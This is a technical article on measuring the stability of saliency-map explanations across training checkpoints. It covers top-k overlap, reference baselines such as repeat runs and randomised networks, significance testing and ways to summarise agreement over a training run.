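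These formulas all assume that every feature is equally likely to reach the top *k*, but some features score highly for almost every input. Black and colleagues found that one network's saliency maps for different customers in a Taiwanese credit data set shared 55% of their top five features. Overlap between checkpoints should therefore exceed *k*/*n*, but exceeding it isn't enough to show that the explanations are stable.

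### Choosing k

The natural choice is the number of features that people will see. If a loan letter lists four reasons, *k* should be 4. No such number exists for most heatmaps, and a single value can then be misleading, as the ten-feature example shows:

| k | Overlap after the swap | Overlap after the reversal | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.3 |
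| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At *k* = 3 the two changes give the same overlap, and at *k* = 4 the swap has no effect on it. The whole curve shows where each change happened, and that the overlap after the reversal drops below chance at *k* = 6 even though it ends at 1. Rank-biased overlap condenses the curve into one number but loses this detail.

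Overlap always reaches 1 when *k* = *n*, because every feature is included, whereas stricter measures can fall as *k* grows. On COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues found that rank agreement decreased with larger *k* because lower-ranked features were less likely to match exactly. If a study reports only one value of *k*, its choice of *k* and measure can therefore make the same maps look more or less stable.

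A fixed *k* also makes overlap hard to compare between inputs of different lengths. For news texts, the same study used *k* = 11, about a quarter of the words in the average text. An 11-word text would then have an overlap of 1 whatever the maps looked like. Setting *k* to a fixed fraction of each text's words, such as a quarter, keeps the overlap expected by chance about the same across texts.

For images, *k* has to suit the resolution of the map. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar used the top 100 of 150,528 values, one for each pixel and colour. Grad-CAM gives a single score per pixel, so if the software copies that score to all three colours, the top 100 values come from only about 33 pixels. One cell of Grad-CAM's 7×7 grid covers 1,024 pixels, so the overlap depends mostly on which cell has the highest score. This may explain why Grad-CAM had a Jaccard index of only 0.314 on ImageNet despite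 its high rank correlation.

LIME has a different problem in the same benchmark. It gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score, and with about 100 superpixels per image, the average superpixel contains about 1,500 values. The top 100 are then an arbitrary selection from one large tie, based on the software's tie-breaking rule. Using superpixels as the features would remove this tie.

### Near-ties at the cut-off

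A feature can enter or leave the top *k* only by crossing the boundary between ranks *k* and *k* + 1. When the scores at those ranks are almost equal, a tiny change can cause a large drop in overlap. Suppose that four features score 0.500, 0.201, 0.200 and 0.099, and that the middle two features swap scores at the next checkpoint. The top-2 overlap falls from 1 to 0.5, although no score has changed by more than 0.001.

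One remedy is to measure how much of map B's total score falls on map A's top features. Ghorbani and colleagues minimize this sum in an attack that lowers the importance of the top features. In the example, map A's top two features hold 70.0% of map B's score, compared with 70.1% for map B's own top two, so the measure correctly shows only a small change.

The reverse can also happen, with a modest numerical distance between two maps hiding a change in the top features. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with six features of a person. The table gives their original scores and two altered maps:

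| Feature | Original | Altered map 1 | Altered map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Income | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Education | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Spouse | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Race | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Age | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Euclidean distance from original | | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Top-3 overlap with original | | 0.67 | 1 |

Map 1 is slightly closer to the original, but income has dropped out of its top three features. This example is mild because the distances are nearly equal. In the paper's image example, the closer map kept 36% of the original's top 50 pixels, while the more distant one kept 92%.

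A small enough distance does guarantee the same top features. Two features whose scores differ by *g* can swap places only if their scores change by a combined total of at least *g*, which requires a Euclidean distance of at least *g*/√2 between the maps. The gap between the third and fourth features in the original map is 0.3, so no map within 0.21 of it can have a different top three. Both altered maps are well outside that range. Whether a distance is small enough therefore depends on the gap at the cut-off, so this gap is worth recording for every map.

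Results from two attacks in the same paper support this on a larger scale. One attack maximized the distance between the original and new maps, and the other tried to push the top features below the rest. On a data set of brain networks, an ordinary neural network kept 81.1% of its top 50 features under the distance attack but only 45.5% under the ranking attack. On Adult, a table of census data, the overlap was almost the same under both attacks, at 87.7% and 87.6%.

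Chen and colleagues also propose a training method, R2ET, which widens the gaps between the scores of the top *k* features and the rest, and limits how fast the scores change with the input. Under the ranking attack, R2ET raised the share of top features kept on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from 59.0% to 85.7%. On a table of bank data, however, the share fell from 83.0% to 80.4%. On COMPAS, the average gap around an input correlated at 0.89 with the number of attack steps needed to make any top feature swap places with a lower one.

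These experiments change the input rather than the weights, so they don't measure drift during training. R2ET would also be an awkward choice for studying that drift, because it trains the model to preserve the feature ranking from the previous training step. High overlap between its checkpoints would partly reflect that objective.

### Neighbouring pixels

Top-k overlap treats a pixel that is off by one position as a complete miss. If the top 100 pixels form a 10×10 block that moves one pixel to the right, the overlap is 0.9. If they are scattered and no two are side by side, the same shift gives an overlap of 0. Integrated gradients often produces scattered pixels, so its overlap can be low even when the map looks much the same.

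Using regions instead of single pixels as the features is usually the best remedy. Krishna and colleagues consider top-k measures meaningless for single pixels and compute them only for superpixels. On superpixels, LIME and KernelSHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank agreement of 0.85. Part of this agreement may be due to chance, because the superpixels came from hand-drawn outlines of objects, which usually divide a picture into only a few parts. But the rank correlation was also high, at 0.90, and it averages zero by chance with any number of regions.

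By contrast, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image, had a rank correlation of 0.001 across pixels. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using regions instead of pixels, because the methods also differed, and LIME and KernelSHAP are closely related.

Overlap with a tolerance radius still compares individual pixels, but a top pixel counts as matched if the other map has a top pixel within *r* pixels of it. The score is the average of the matched shares in the two directions. The disadvantage is that chance matches increase quickly with the radius. For the top 500 pixels of a 224×224 map, ordinary overlap is about 0.01 by chance. Allowing three pixels in every direction gives each pixel 49 possible positions for a match, which raises the chance level to about 0.39 for randomly scattered pixels.

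The distance between the maps' centres of mass measures how far the attribution has moved. Ghorbani and colleagues take absolute scores, divide them by their total and compute the average position:

$$C=\sum_{i,j} I_{ij}\begin{pmatrix} i\\ j\end{pmatrix}$$

Here *I* is the rescaled score of the pixel in row *i* and column *j*. If the only positive cell of a 7×7 map moves from a corner to the next cell in the same row, the centre moves by 1. If it moves to the opposite corner, the centre moves by about 8.5. The top-1 overlap is 0 in both cases.

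The centre of mass can also stay the same when the most important features change. A map that highlights both lungs equally may have the same centre as one that highlights only the spine between them, so the distance between the centres is 0 even though the top features do not overlap.

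## Deciding what counts as high or low agreement

Suppose two teams compare maps from epochs 8 and 9, and both get an average Spearman correlation of 0.80. Each team then measures repeat-run agreement, which is the correlation between maps from two runs of the explanation method on the same checkpoint and input. Each also measures the correlation between maps of different inputs at one checkpoint.

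| Maps compared | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Same input, epochs 8 and 9 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Same input, same checkpoint, two runs | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Different inputs, same checkpoint | 0.10 | 0.75 |

Team A's maps from different epochs agree almost as well as its maps from two runs at the same epoch, so there is little sign of drift. Team B's method has no randomness, yet its maps of one X-ray at two epochs are barely more alike than its maps of two different patients. Subtracting the lower reference from the agreement across epochs, then dividing by the gap between the upper and lower references, gives 0.97 for Team A and 0.20 for Team B. This score depends on which lower reference a team picks, so readers also need the raw numbers.

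### Repeat runs as the upper reference

When a method draws random samples, as LIME and KernelSHAP do, its noise lowers the agreement between checkpoints even if the network has not changed. Charles Spearman, the psychologist after whom rho is named, published a correction for this problem in 1904:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

Here *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities of the two maps, estimated from the repeat-run agreement at each checkpoint. If the observed correlation is 0.72 and both reliabilities are 0.80, the corrected correlation is 0.72/0.80, or 0.90. Explanation drift falls from 0.28 to 0.10, so almost two-thirds of it came from the explanation method.

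In the formula, each score is the sum of a stable part and a random error. The errors increase the spread of scores in each map, which is in the denominator of the correlation, but on average they don't change the numerator.

The correction can change the shape of a drift curve. Suppose the true correlation between neighbouring epochs is always 0.90, while the repeat-run agreement rises from 0.5 at the first epochs to 0.9 at the last. The observed correlation then rises from 0.45 to 0.81. The uncorrected curve would make the explanation appear to become more stable, although only the noise has shrunk.

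The correction is valid only if the errors are independent of the stable scores and of each other. Using the same LIME masks at both checkpoints breaks this assumption because it gives the two maps similar errors. These shared errors raise the observed correlation, so dividing it by 0.80 overcorrects, sometimes to a value above 1. A correlation from shared masks should therefore stay uncorrected, or the maps should be recomputed with independent masks and the correction applied to the new correlation.

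Correcting for low reliability also magnifies estimation error. With a repeat-run agreement of 0.3, an observed correlation of 0.24 ± 0.05 becomes 0.80 ± 0.17 after correction, even if the reliability is known exactly. Drawing more samples per map is a better use of computing time than correcting such an imprecise correlation.

Spearman's formula applies to Pearson's correlation and is only approximate for ranks. The approximation is good when scores are jointly normal. In the example above, the formula would estimate a true rho of 0.891 as 0.895. But noise can move a feature many places in the ranking if other features have nearly the same score, and may not move a feature that scores well above the rest. Rank errors therefore depend on the scores, while the formula assumes they do not.

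Grad-CAM and integrated gradients give the same map each time they are run on the same checkpoint and input, apart from small rounding differences, so their upper reference is 1 and no correction is needed. This repeatability is not evidence that the maps are right.

A single reference distribution for the whole probe set can also hide differences between inputs. *A numerical variability approach to results stability tests* (2023) handles a similar problem in brain imaging by building a separate reference distribution for each person. The test should accept that person's results and reject other people's. Each person had settings at which their own results passed, but these settings differed from person to person. With little smoothing, the test rejected even the reference person's own result, and it accepted more results as the smoothing increased.

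The same design would work for checkpoints. For each X-ray, one could collect 20 agreement scores from repeat runs on the same checkpoint, and count the explanation as changed if the agreement between checkpoints is lower than all of them. Under this rule, a fresh run on the same checkpoint should usually count as unchanged, and a map of another patient should count as changed.

### Random weights as a lower reference

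A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any agreement between its maps and those of a trained network must come from the image, the architecture or the explanation method. Adebayo and colleagues based their randomisation test on this idea. They randomised the layers cumulatively, from the output layer towards the input, and also one at a time while keeping the rest unchanged. In a separate test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until training accuracy exceeded 95%, though accuracy on new images was no better than guessing.

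The clearest failure was guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients during the backward pass. Its maps hardly changed no matter which layers were random. Under this method, any two checkpoints would appear to agree, even the first and last of a run. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, while integrated gradients responded clearly to the weights only when the scores kept their signs.

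Researchers had already disagreed over the difference between signed and absolute scores. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), a first version of the work, reported that random and trained networks gave similar explanations. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the result for integrated gradients to taking absolute values and to including pixels that must score zero because they are black in both the image and the baseline.

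Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST picture is black. If a fraction *f* of the features is zero in both maps and the other scores are positive and unrelated, rho is on average about

$$\rho_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{3f}{3f+(1-f)^2}$$

If two absolute saliency maps are zero at the same features and their other values are unrelated, their Spearman correlation is still about 0.86 when half the features are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. A correlation of 0.98 between two checkpoints' absolute maps of a handwritten digit could therefore come entirely from shared zeros. Zeros in Grad-CAM maps have the same effect when they fall in the same cells.

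When Sundararajan and Taly dropped the black pixels but kept the absolute values, the correlation levelled off at around 0.4. It stayed above zero because integrated gradients multiplies each score by the pixel's brightness. Multiplying the same picture by two random lists of numbers gave an average correlation of 0.424, which is the right lower reference for that case. With signs kept, the correlation fell to 0.0. In a later paper, Adebayo and colleagues respond to this criticism and report correlations both with absolute values and with signs kept.

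### How far to trust the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images confounds the test. An MNIST image contains only a single digit, so maps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight it, and both may be right. They therefore built tasks in which the correct maps had to differ, including one that placed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only one determining the label. The random network's maps highlighted both objects, while the trained network's maps highlighted only the relevant one, even with guided backpropagation. They judged this by eye on a few examples, but the point is convincing. It also suggests including images with several objects in a probe set, because the map of a single centred object can't change much.

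Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that a map of pure noise gets close to the best possible result when the randomization test uses SSIM, because noise has no covariance with the original map and so its similarity to that map is very low. Under this measure, a noisy method can therefore look more sensitive to the weights than a smooth one simply because it is noisy.

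They also show that randomising the top layers of a network leaves much of it intact. Strongly active channels in the lower layers tend to dominate the output regardless of the random weights above them. In a ResNet-34, randomising one late layer barely changed the explanation, because a skip connection carries the signal around that layer. The class scores before and after randomisation were also strongly correlated, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar.

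Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether the weights affect a map, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. For checkpoints, this means that each method needs its own lower reference, which should come from a fully randomised network. A network described as fully randomised still needs checking, because a rerun of the test in *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) kept the trained values of the normalisation layers and, for a vision transformer, of parts of the attention layers.

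Methods that modify the gradient seem to cause most of the outright failures. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that doesn't modify the gradient, including DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, responded when the model's weights were randomized.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. Its title refers to a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found regions that appeared to respond. The paper recommends running the full analysis on *B* randomised networks and computing

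$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B+1}$$

To apply this to checkpoints, one can compare the epoch 8 maps with those of 20 random networks and count how many of the 20 average scores are at least as high as the agreement between epochs 8 and 9. If none are, *p* is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100 networks, the lowest possible *p* is 0.0099.

The paper's experiments use probes, simple classifiers that try to read information from a network's internal activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing. But no layer was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 100 randomly reinitialised copies, so a score can be far above zero and still be no better than a random network's.

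*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists partly trained checkpoints as possible comparisons, and stresses that different comparisons answer different questions. In fine-tuning, the pretrained network is a better reference than a random one, because all the checkpoints inherit the same pretrained features, which alone can make their explanations agree more with each other than with a random network's. If the explanations from epochs 8 and 9 agree with each other no more than they agree with the pretrained network's, their agreement may have little to do with the new task.

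### Other inputs and fixed maps

Comparing maps of different inputs at one checkpoint requires no extra maps, because each image can be paired with another from the probe set. Same-class and different-class pairs are compared separately. The resulting agreement includes any similarity that comes from what the network and method do to every image, such as ignoring the borders of an X-ray.

This comparison can also reveal a measure that does not work. *Playing the Network Backward* proposes a distance between the paths that attribution takes through a network. For VGG-16, one version of this distance was 1.000 whether the two images came from the same class, came from different classes, or were random noise. Without those reference values, a distance of 1.000 between two checkpoints would have looked like a large change.

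A fixed map is cruder but useful when objects tend to be in the middle of the picture. One can score each cell by its closeness to the centre, without using a network or the image, and correlate the result with the map from each checkpoint. If both correlations are 0.7 and the maps are otherwise unrelated, they will still correlate at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. A partial correlation removes the shared component:

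$$r_{12\cdot c}=\frac{r_{12}-r_{1c}\,r_{2c}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{1c}^2)(1-r_{2c}^2)}}$$

Here *r*₁₂ is the agreement between checkpoints, and the other two terms are each checkpoint's correlation with the fixed map. An agreement of 0.80 falls to 0.61 if both correlations are 0.7, and to −0.05 if both are 0.9. The adjustment overcorrects if the network does rely on the centre, so the adjusted value is best reported alongside the original.

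An edge detector offers a lower reference that depends on the image but not on the network. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, give a good reason to include one. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first condition, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The networks trained in the first condition clearly used the watermark, because their AUROC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class.

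Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the attribution maps gave to the watermark area, while the training condition explained at most 3%. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge filter. Maps from two checkpoints could therefore agree because both trace the same edges, even if only one checkpoint relies on the watermark.

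Clark and colleagues used absolute values throughout, which makes maps look less dependent on the weights, as the dispute over integrated gradients showed. Their five methods included integrated gradients and GradientSHAP but not Grad-CAM or LIME. Their finding best supports a warning about pixel maps that use absolute values.

### Separately trained networks

Agreement between networks trained with different seeds shows how much explanations vary between equally good solutions to the same task. This makes it a useful reference for judging how much explanations change within one run, though it is neither an upper nor a lower limit.

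For *Selective Ensembles*, Black and colleagues trained 500 networks on each of several data tables and compared the gradient maps of 24 of them in pairs. They varied either the random seed or a single training example. In this table, the number in brackets is the agreement between maps of different inputs in the same network:

| Data | Top-5 overlap, seeds | Top-5 overlap, one example | Spearman, seeds | Spearman, one example |
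|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.27 (0.20) | 0.49 (0.20) | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.59 (0.01) |
| Adult | 0.83 (0.46) | 0.89 (0.46) | 0.83 (0.09) | 0.91 (0.15) |
| Seizure | 0.12 (0.14) | 0.25 (0.09) | 0.32 (0.29) | 0.57 (0.23) |
| Warfarin | 0.67 (0.37) | 0.92 (0.36) | 0.72 (0.15) | 0.96 (0.12) |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.76 (0.55) | 0.91 (0.56) | 0.75 (0.35) | 0.95 (0.35) |

The Seizure networks were about 98% accurate, but two networks' top five features for the same recording overlapped no more than one network's top five features for two different recordings. Removing just one of the 800 training cases in the German Credit data lowered the correlation to 0.59. Part of that drop may come from changed predictions, since each map explains the class its network predicts.

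The order of the datasets can also change when they are compared by the bracketed numbers. Across seeds, Taiwanese Credit has a slightly higher correlation than Warfarin (0.75 against 0.72), but after rescaling between the different-input reference and 1, Warfarin is higher (0.67 against 0.62).

In a checkpoint study on the Taiwanese data, an agreement of 0.95 between two epochs would match the effect of changing one training example, and an agreement of 0.75 would match the effect of retraining the network from a new seed.

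Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, at the University of Louvain, examined how best to summarise variation between seeds in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*. They fine-tuned 200 copies of a French language model to distinguish news reports from opinion pieces, then filtered models and texts as Loncour and colleagues did, which left 100 models to compare. They started with a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the variance across words of the average explanation, and the noise is the variance of each word's score across models, averaged over the words.

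They found that this ratio can miss an important difference. In the following invented example, two models score four words:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Signal / noise | Correlation of each model with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.25 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Case B | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 0, 3, 2, 5 | 1.25 | 0.60 and 0.87 |

Between the cases, the models swap their scores for the second and fourth words, so each word keeps the same average and variance and the ratio stays at 1.25. But the models rank the words in the same order only in case A. Bogaert and colleagues therefore prefer the correlation with the average explanation, and add box plots to show which words vary. The correlation also misses some differences, since adding a constant to all of one model's scores leaves it unchanged.

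Saliency maps correlate more strongly with the average of many maps than with one another. If each map consists of a shared pattern plus independent noise, its correlation with the average is roughly the square root of the correlation between two individual maps. The correlation of about 0.7 that Loncour and colleagues found for their hardest class would then correspond to about 0.49 between two individual models. The pairwise figure is the appropriate reference for comparing two checkpoints.

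Agreement also depends on how much of the model is trained. When Bogaert and colleagues froze the language model and trained only its output layers, the explanations varied much less. For one 51-word text, the seven most important words in each of the 100 frozen models came from the same ten words, whereas those in the fully fine-tuned models came from most of the text. A study that unfreezes layers partway through a run therefore needs a separate standard for high and low agreement in each phase.

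### Why ordinary p-values fail on smooth maps

The p-value that statistical software usually prints beside a correlation is calculated as if the pairs of values were independent. Neighbouring pixels in a heatmap are not independent, because they are nearly equal. With 50,176 independent pixels, random correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.0045, so even a correlation of 0.01 would count as significant. Two unrelated smooth maps can correlate more strongly than that by chance.

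Suppose two saliency maps each cover a ring of 800 pixels, and each has one peak and falls linearly on both sides to the opposite point. If the peaks are 100 pixels apart, the correlation is 0.69, and the ordinary p-value is far below one in a trillion. But two peaks placed at random are within 100 pixels of each other a quarter of the time, so the correct p-value is about 0.25.

A better test compares the observed correlation with correlations from artificial maps that are just as smooth as the real one. There are several ways to make them:

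- Shift one map by a random distance, moving whatever leaves one edge to the opposite edge. A 7×7 Grad-CAM map has 48 such shifts, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/49, or 0.02.
- Split the map into waves of different widths with a Fourier transform, keep the strength of each wave, randomise its position and add the waves together again. This gives as many artificial maps as needed, though it also wraps around the edges.
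- Blur random noise until neighbouring pixels are as similar as in the real map. This avoids the wrapping but requires a good match at short and long distances.

The formula from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* then gives the p-value, with artificial maps in place of random networks.

All three methods preserve smoothness but destroy the usual layout of the maps. If every map is brightest in the centre, shifting one moves its bright area away, so even maps of unrelated images will seem to agree significantly by comparison. Real maps of other images keep the smoothness, the bright centre and any artefacts of the method, so they are usually the best comparison when the probe set is large enough. The artificial maps are more useful for testing a single image.

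A small p-value is still not enough to show that explanations are stable. Even a mean correlation of 0.05 over 500 inputs can be clearly different from chance, but it is too low to call the explanations stable. The correlation's distance from the upper and lower references is more informative.

### Confidence intervals over inputs and runs

The bootstrap gives an interval for the average agreement without assuming any particular distribution. For a probe set of 500 images, one draws 500 images at random with replacement and recomputes the average. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. One should draw whole images, never individual pixels, or draw patients if some have several X-rays. Any correction for attenuation should be recomputed in every repetition, because the reliabilities it uses are also estimates.

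Two drift values should be compared on the same sample of images. Suppose the scores for each pair of epochs have a standard deviation of 0.17 across images, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.8. With 500 images, the margin of error for the difference is about ±0.009. With a separate sample for each drift value, it would be ±0.021, too wide to detect a real change of 0.02.

An interval over images describes only the run that produced the checkpoints, so conclusions about a training procedure require an interval over several runs. Bogaert and colleagues compute an interval across models by first converting each correlation with arctanh, which makes the values closer to normally distributed. They then take the average plus or minus two standard errors and convert the ends back. If the converted values from 100 models average 1.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the interval runs from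 0.78 to 0.82. Adding models narrows the interval, but adding words to the text may not.

With several runs, a two-level bootstrap draws runs first and then images. This works poorly for three runs, which allow only ten different combinations. An interval of two standard errors on either side of the mean is also too narrow for so few runs, and a t-interval is more accurate. If three runs have average agreements of 0.74, 0.81 and 0.85, their mean is 0.80 and the 95% t-interval is roughly 0.66 to 0.94, even if the 500 images estimate each run's average to within 0.015.

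## Summarising agreement over a whole training run

A run saved at its start and after each of 20 epochs has 21 checkpoints, which make 210 pairs. Comparing every pair on a probe set of 500 images gives 105,000 agreement scores. These must be reduced to a curve or a single number, and the method used determines which changes remain visible.

### Successive and anchored comparison

A successive comparison matches each checkpoint with the previous one, which shows when the maps change fastest. An anchored comparison matches every checkpoint with a fixed reference, usually the final checkpoint, which shows how far each map is from the one users will see.

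Saliency maps can agree closely from one checkpoint to the next and still change a lot over the whole run. Suppose that maps from neighbouring checkpoints have a Pearson correlation of 0.95, and that each change is random and independent of the earlier ones (a first-order process). The correlations then multiply, so maps 20 checkpoints apart have a correlation of only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

The successive scores in these three invented runs all average 0.95:

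| What happens over 20 steps | Average successive score | Midpoint and final map | First and final map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small random changes accumulate | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| The map fluctuates around a fixed pattern | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The map changes completely at step 5 and at no other time | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0 |

In the last run, 19 of the scores are 1 and one is 0. A plot of the successive scores would show this jump, but it would not distinguish the other two runs, because both of their curves are flat at 0.95.

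The figure of 0.36 also depends on the changes being independent. A correlation of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18° between two maps. If every step turns the map in the same direction, the angle between the first and last maps passes 90° after five steps, and their correlation falls to zero. If later steps undo earlier ones, the first and last maps could be identical. The total change therefore can't be calculated from the scores between successive checkpoints alone.

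Noise from the explanation method complicates the calculation further. Suppose LIME has a repeat-run agreement of 0.80, and its maps would correlate at 0.95 per step without the noise. With fresh random samples for each map, the observed correlation between neighbouring checkpoints is 0.80 × 0.95, or 0.76. Over 20 steps, the first and last maps correlate at 0.80 × 0.95²⁰, or about 0.29, because the noise lowers each comparison only once. Raising 0.76 to the 20th power would count the noise 20 times and give 0.004. A plot of average agreement against the number of steps between checkpoints separates noise from drift. The curve gives the repeat-run agreement when extended back to a gap of zero, and its fall from that value is the drift.

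Sengupta and colleagues prove that the distance between two checkpoints' integrated-gradients maps is at most a constant times the distance between their weights, provided the gradients vary smoothly with the weights. Smaller weight updates therefore tighten the bound on drift, and a schedule that lowers the learning rate to zero also pushes drift between successive checkpoints to zero.

Anchored curves tend to rise as they approach the anchor, even if the maps have not settled. In the run where changes accumulate, agreement with the final map rises from 0.36 at the start to 0.95 one step before the end. This is weak evidence of convergence, because the final map is only where training happened to stop. A simple test is to move the anchor to an earlier checkpoint. With checkpoint 15 as the reference, agreement in that run falls to 0.77 by checkpoint 20, whereas it would stay high in a run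 that had settled by checkpoint 15.

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, provide a real anchored curve, although they rank training examples rather than pixels. They trained a small network to score three possible actions, then fitted a linear model to its last hidden layer. This let them write each fitted score as a weighted sum over the 500 training examples. At each checkpoint they found the 30 examples with the largest coefficients, ignoring sign, and computed the Jaccard index with the 30 at epoch 2,000. The results are averages over five seeds:

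| Epoch | Jaccard index with the final top 30 | *R*² between fitted and network scores | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.427 | −2,668 | 184.7 |
| 25 | 0.389 | −2,369 | 169.1 |
| 100 | 0.434 | −7.9 | 84.7 |
| 500 | 0.539 | 0.981 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.999 | 0.3 |
| 2,000 | 1 (compared with itself) | 1.000 | 0.1 |

A negative *R*² means the fitted scores were worse than guessing the network's average score. By epoch 500 the fitted scores were almost exactly right, but the leading examples were still changing. A Jaccard index of 0.539 corresponds to about 21 shared examples out of 30, and 0.708 to about 25. Different leading examples can produce the same total score because the total is a sum of many contributions.

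Two sets of 30 drawn at random from 500 would have a Jaccard index of about 0.03, but the barely trained network already scored 0.427, so much of the overlap probably came from the inputs and the fitting method. Agreement at epoch 500 was only a fifth of the way from 0.427 to full agreement, and at epoch 1,000 it was about halfway.

The training error also fell eightfold between epochs 500 and 1,000, so performance was not constant during these changes. Yan and colleagues compared each checkpoint only with the final one, so their curve does not show whether the leading examples were settling or still changing at a steady rate.

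### The full checkpoint-by-checkpoint matrix

Comparing every pair of checkpoints answers that question with little extra computation, because making the maps is the slow part and each map can be reused in all of its comparisons. Storage is manageable too. For 21 checkpoints and 500 images, 7×7 Grad-CAM maps contain about half a million numbers. Integrated-gradients maps with one score for each of 50,176 pixels contain about 527 million, which take up 2.1 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

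Here is an invented matrix for a five-epoch run:

| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Epoch 2 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Epoch 3 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Epoch 4 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Epoch 5 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1 |

The scores between successive epochs are next to the diagonal, and the last column compares each epoch with the final one. Every pair among epochs 3 to 5 agrees at 0.94 or above, so the map had largely settled by epoch 3. If independent changes had kept accumulating, epochs 3 and 5 would agree at about 0.95², or 0.90. The gap between that value and the observed score is small over two steps, and a longer block would more clearly distinguish a settled map from one that was still changing.

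A map that alternates between two patterns produces a chequered matrix. For one of their proofs, Sengupta and colleagues construct an artificial explanation method that adds a fixed list of numbers to the map at even checkpoints and subtracts it at odd ones. Neighbouring maps then differ by twice that list, however little the weights have changed. If the underlying map stays the same, checkpoints two steps apart agree perfectly, so anyone who saved only every second checkpoint would see no drift.

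The 210 pairwise agreement scores for a 21-checkpoint run come from just 21 saliency maps per image, so they aren't independent. A bootstrap over images should therefore recompute the whole agreement matrix for each resample.

### Averaging over the inputs

Each entry in the matrix is an average over the probe set, and the order of the steps matters. Suppose that two X-rays each have two regions, and their maps swap between epochs:

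| | Epoch 8 | Epoch 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Map of X-ray 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Map of X-ray 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Mean map | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The mean map is the same at both epochs, so its cosine similarity is 1. But in each X-ray's own map, all the attribution has moved to the other region, so its cosine similarity is 0.

Sengupta and colleagues compare mean maps in one of their measures, to test whether explanations change when the data shift, for example from one season to another. The two data sets contain different inputs, so the maps cannot be paired. Maps from different checkpoints are computed on the same inputs, so there is no reason to give up the pairing.

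Very different sets of per-image scores can have the same average. For 500 images, an average of 0.80 could mean that every score is close to 0.80, or that 400 images have a score of 1 and the other 100 have a score of 0.

A histogram would distinguish these two cases, and so would reporting the 5th and 10th percentiles alongside the average. With 500 images, the 5th percentile depends on about 25 of them, so it needs a wider interval than the average. It also falls when the explanation method is noisy, because some images will score low by chance, so it should be compared with the same percentile of the repeat-run scores.

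The 5th percentile can also be low at every step either because the explanations for the same 25 images change every time or because different images each have one bad step. Averaging each image's scores over the run before taking the percentile distinguishes these cases, because only persistently unstable images will then have low averages.

### The Reasoning Stabilization Point

Dhayalkar reduces the whole successive curve to a single epoch, the Reasoning Stabilization Point (RSP). The explanation method is gradient × input, which multiplies each token's embedding by the gradient of the true class's score. After taking absolute values and rescaling each map to sum to 1, one computes the average drift over the probe set *P* of 500 validation texts:

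$$D_t=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\big[1-\rho\big(\tilde E_t(x),\tilde E_{t-1}(x)\big)\big]$$

Here *Ẽ* is the map at the epoch given by its subscript, and ρ is Spearman's correlation. For a run of *T* epochs and a window of *w* drift values, the RSP is

$$\mathrm{RSP}=\min\Big\{t:\frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=0}^{w-1}D_{t+k}\le\tau\Big\},\qquad \tau=\mathrm{median}(D_2,\dots,D_T)$$

In words, it is the first epoch at which the average drift over the window is no higher than the run's median drift.

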